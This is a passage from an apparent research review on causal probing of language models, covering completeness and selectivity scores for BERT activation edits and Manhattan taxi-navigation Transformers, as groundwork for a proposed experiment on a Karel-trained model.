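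Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They used the language model BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The edits changed whether the activations represent the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, and were supposed to leave the grammatical number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged.

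The researchers checked each edit with separate probes, trained on different sentences from the probes that made the edits. Completeness measures how close the separate probe's reading of the subject comes to the intended value, and selectivity measures how little its reading of the other noun changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

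The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, swaps the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | non-linear, swaps the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | non-linear, swaps the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | non-linear, swaps the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
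| INLP | linear, erases the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, erases the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both measures. Erasing the value was the least reliable, perhaps because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the edited activations correspond to no possible input. A Karel robot always faces some direction, so erasing its direction would cause the same problem, and swapping one direction for another is the better test.

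The non-linear edits were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. In Karel, linear probes predict which way the robot faces much less accurately than deeper probes do, so a linear edit that failed to change the instructions the model writes would be weak evidence that the model ignores the robot's state.

Without edits, BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of sentences. AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most edit strengths, so BERT nearly always chose the form that suited the edited subject. Random damage should have left BERT right about half the time. But these edits came in the last layer, just before BERT chooses a word, so they may have acted on the choice of verb more than on a representation that BERT goes on to use. An edit to a late layer of the Karel model would have the same weakness.

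Perfect selectivity would also be the wrong goal in Karel. Turning the robot changes which square lies ahead of it, so an edit to the facing must sometimes change the obstacle feature too, or the model receives a state that cannot occur on that grid. The offset and grid layout should stay the same.

Some properties are also harder to edit cleanly than others. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited a small network that predicts how two objects move and collide. A single edit to an object's velocity made the network's predictions follow the intended new path for 12 steps, but edits to position failed the checks for unwanted side effects. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that earlier researchers struggled to edit the features that linear probes found. It used sparse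 autoencoders instead, which re-express the activations as a longer list of features with only a few active at once.

### A Transformer that navigates Manhattan

The model most similar to the Karel model gives taxi directions. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on rides through Manhattan. Each ride's text gives the origin, the destination and the turns, but not the intersections in between, much as the Karel text gives the first and last grids and the instructions, but not the grids in between.

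According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), the navigation models gave nearly perfect directions, but the maps researchers reconstructed from the models' output had hundreds of streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. They also tested whether the models allowed the same continuations for two routes that end at the same place, as a model should if it represents both as one state. None of the navigation models did well. The researchers concluded that the models had produced accurate output from an incoherent map.

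Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside one of these models, the one trained on random walks, and found an accurate map. At layer 18 they could identify 99.6% of the city's intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. They also tested whether the model uses this map, in several ways:

- They changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its goal and checked whether the model's next move would reach the goal from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.
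- They found a part of the activations that encodes the direction of the goal. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but rarely found distant goals.
- They erased information from earlier points in the ride. Erasing past positions made the present intersection harder to identify, while erasing past moves did not.

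The 99.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because one success was enough for an intersection to count. The other two results are stronger. The last one suggests that the model tracks its position from step to step rather than recomputing it from the list of moves. In Karel, that would distinguish a model that holds the robot's state from one that holds only a record of the program's syntax.

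Beckmann and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to crowding. The model stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. On unusually long rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and a neighbouring representation can override it and lead to an illegal move. In one test, the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides, although the researchers could still read the taxi's true position with 99% accuracy. Strengthening the signal for the true position or removing the noise around it usually removed most of the probability of an illegal move. The researchers used edits of the same size in random directions as controls.

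They also re-examined 146 pairs of routes from the test of matching continuations. In all 146, including the 94 pairs that failed the test, the activations indicated the right intersection for both routes. A failure on this test therefore does not show that the model has confused two places. The earlier conclusion about an incoherent map looks too strong, at least for this model, but the finding that the model's directions are fragile still holds.

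Other evidence is less favourable. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes later work by Vafa and colleagues in which models recovered the structure of a line with two or three positions but diverged from it as the number of positions grew. On Othello, the models predicted legal moves accurately but did badly at inferring the whole board. The Karel robot can occupy 64 squares and face four ways, so it has many more states than a line of three positions. However, the line and Othello experiments measured how closely the models' behaviour follows the true states, and did not edit the activations.

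The taxi model makes it more plausible that the Karel model uses the robot's state, since a similar network learned to do so from similar text. However, every taxi ride takes place on the same streets, so the taxi model can store the map in its weights, whereas each Karel grid has its own obstacles, which the Karel model has to read from the specification. The taxi model's success therefore does not show that a network can track a position on a new map.

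A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that edits the activations of a model trained on Karel. The experiment would take little compute or effort by current standards, because the model is small and its code is public. A researcher would need the model, separate probes for each layer, and a second set of probes to check the edits.
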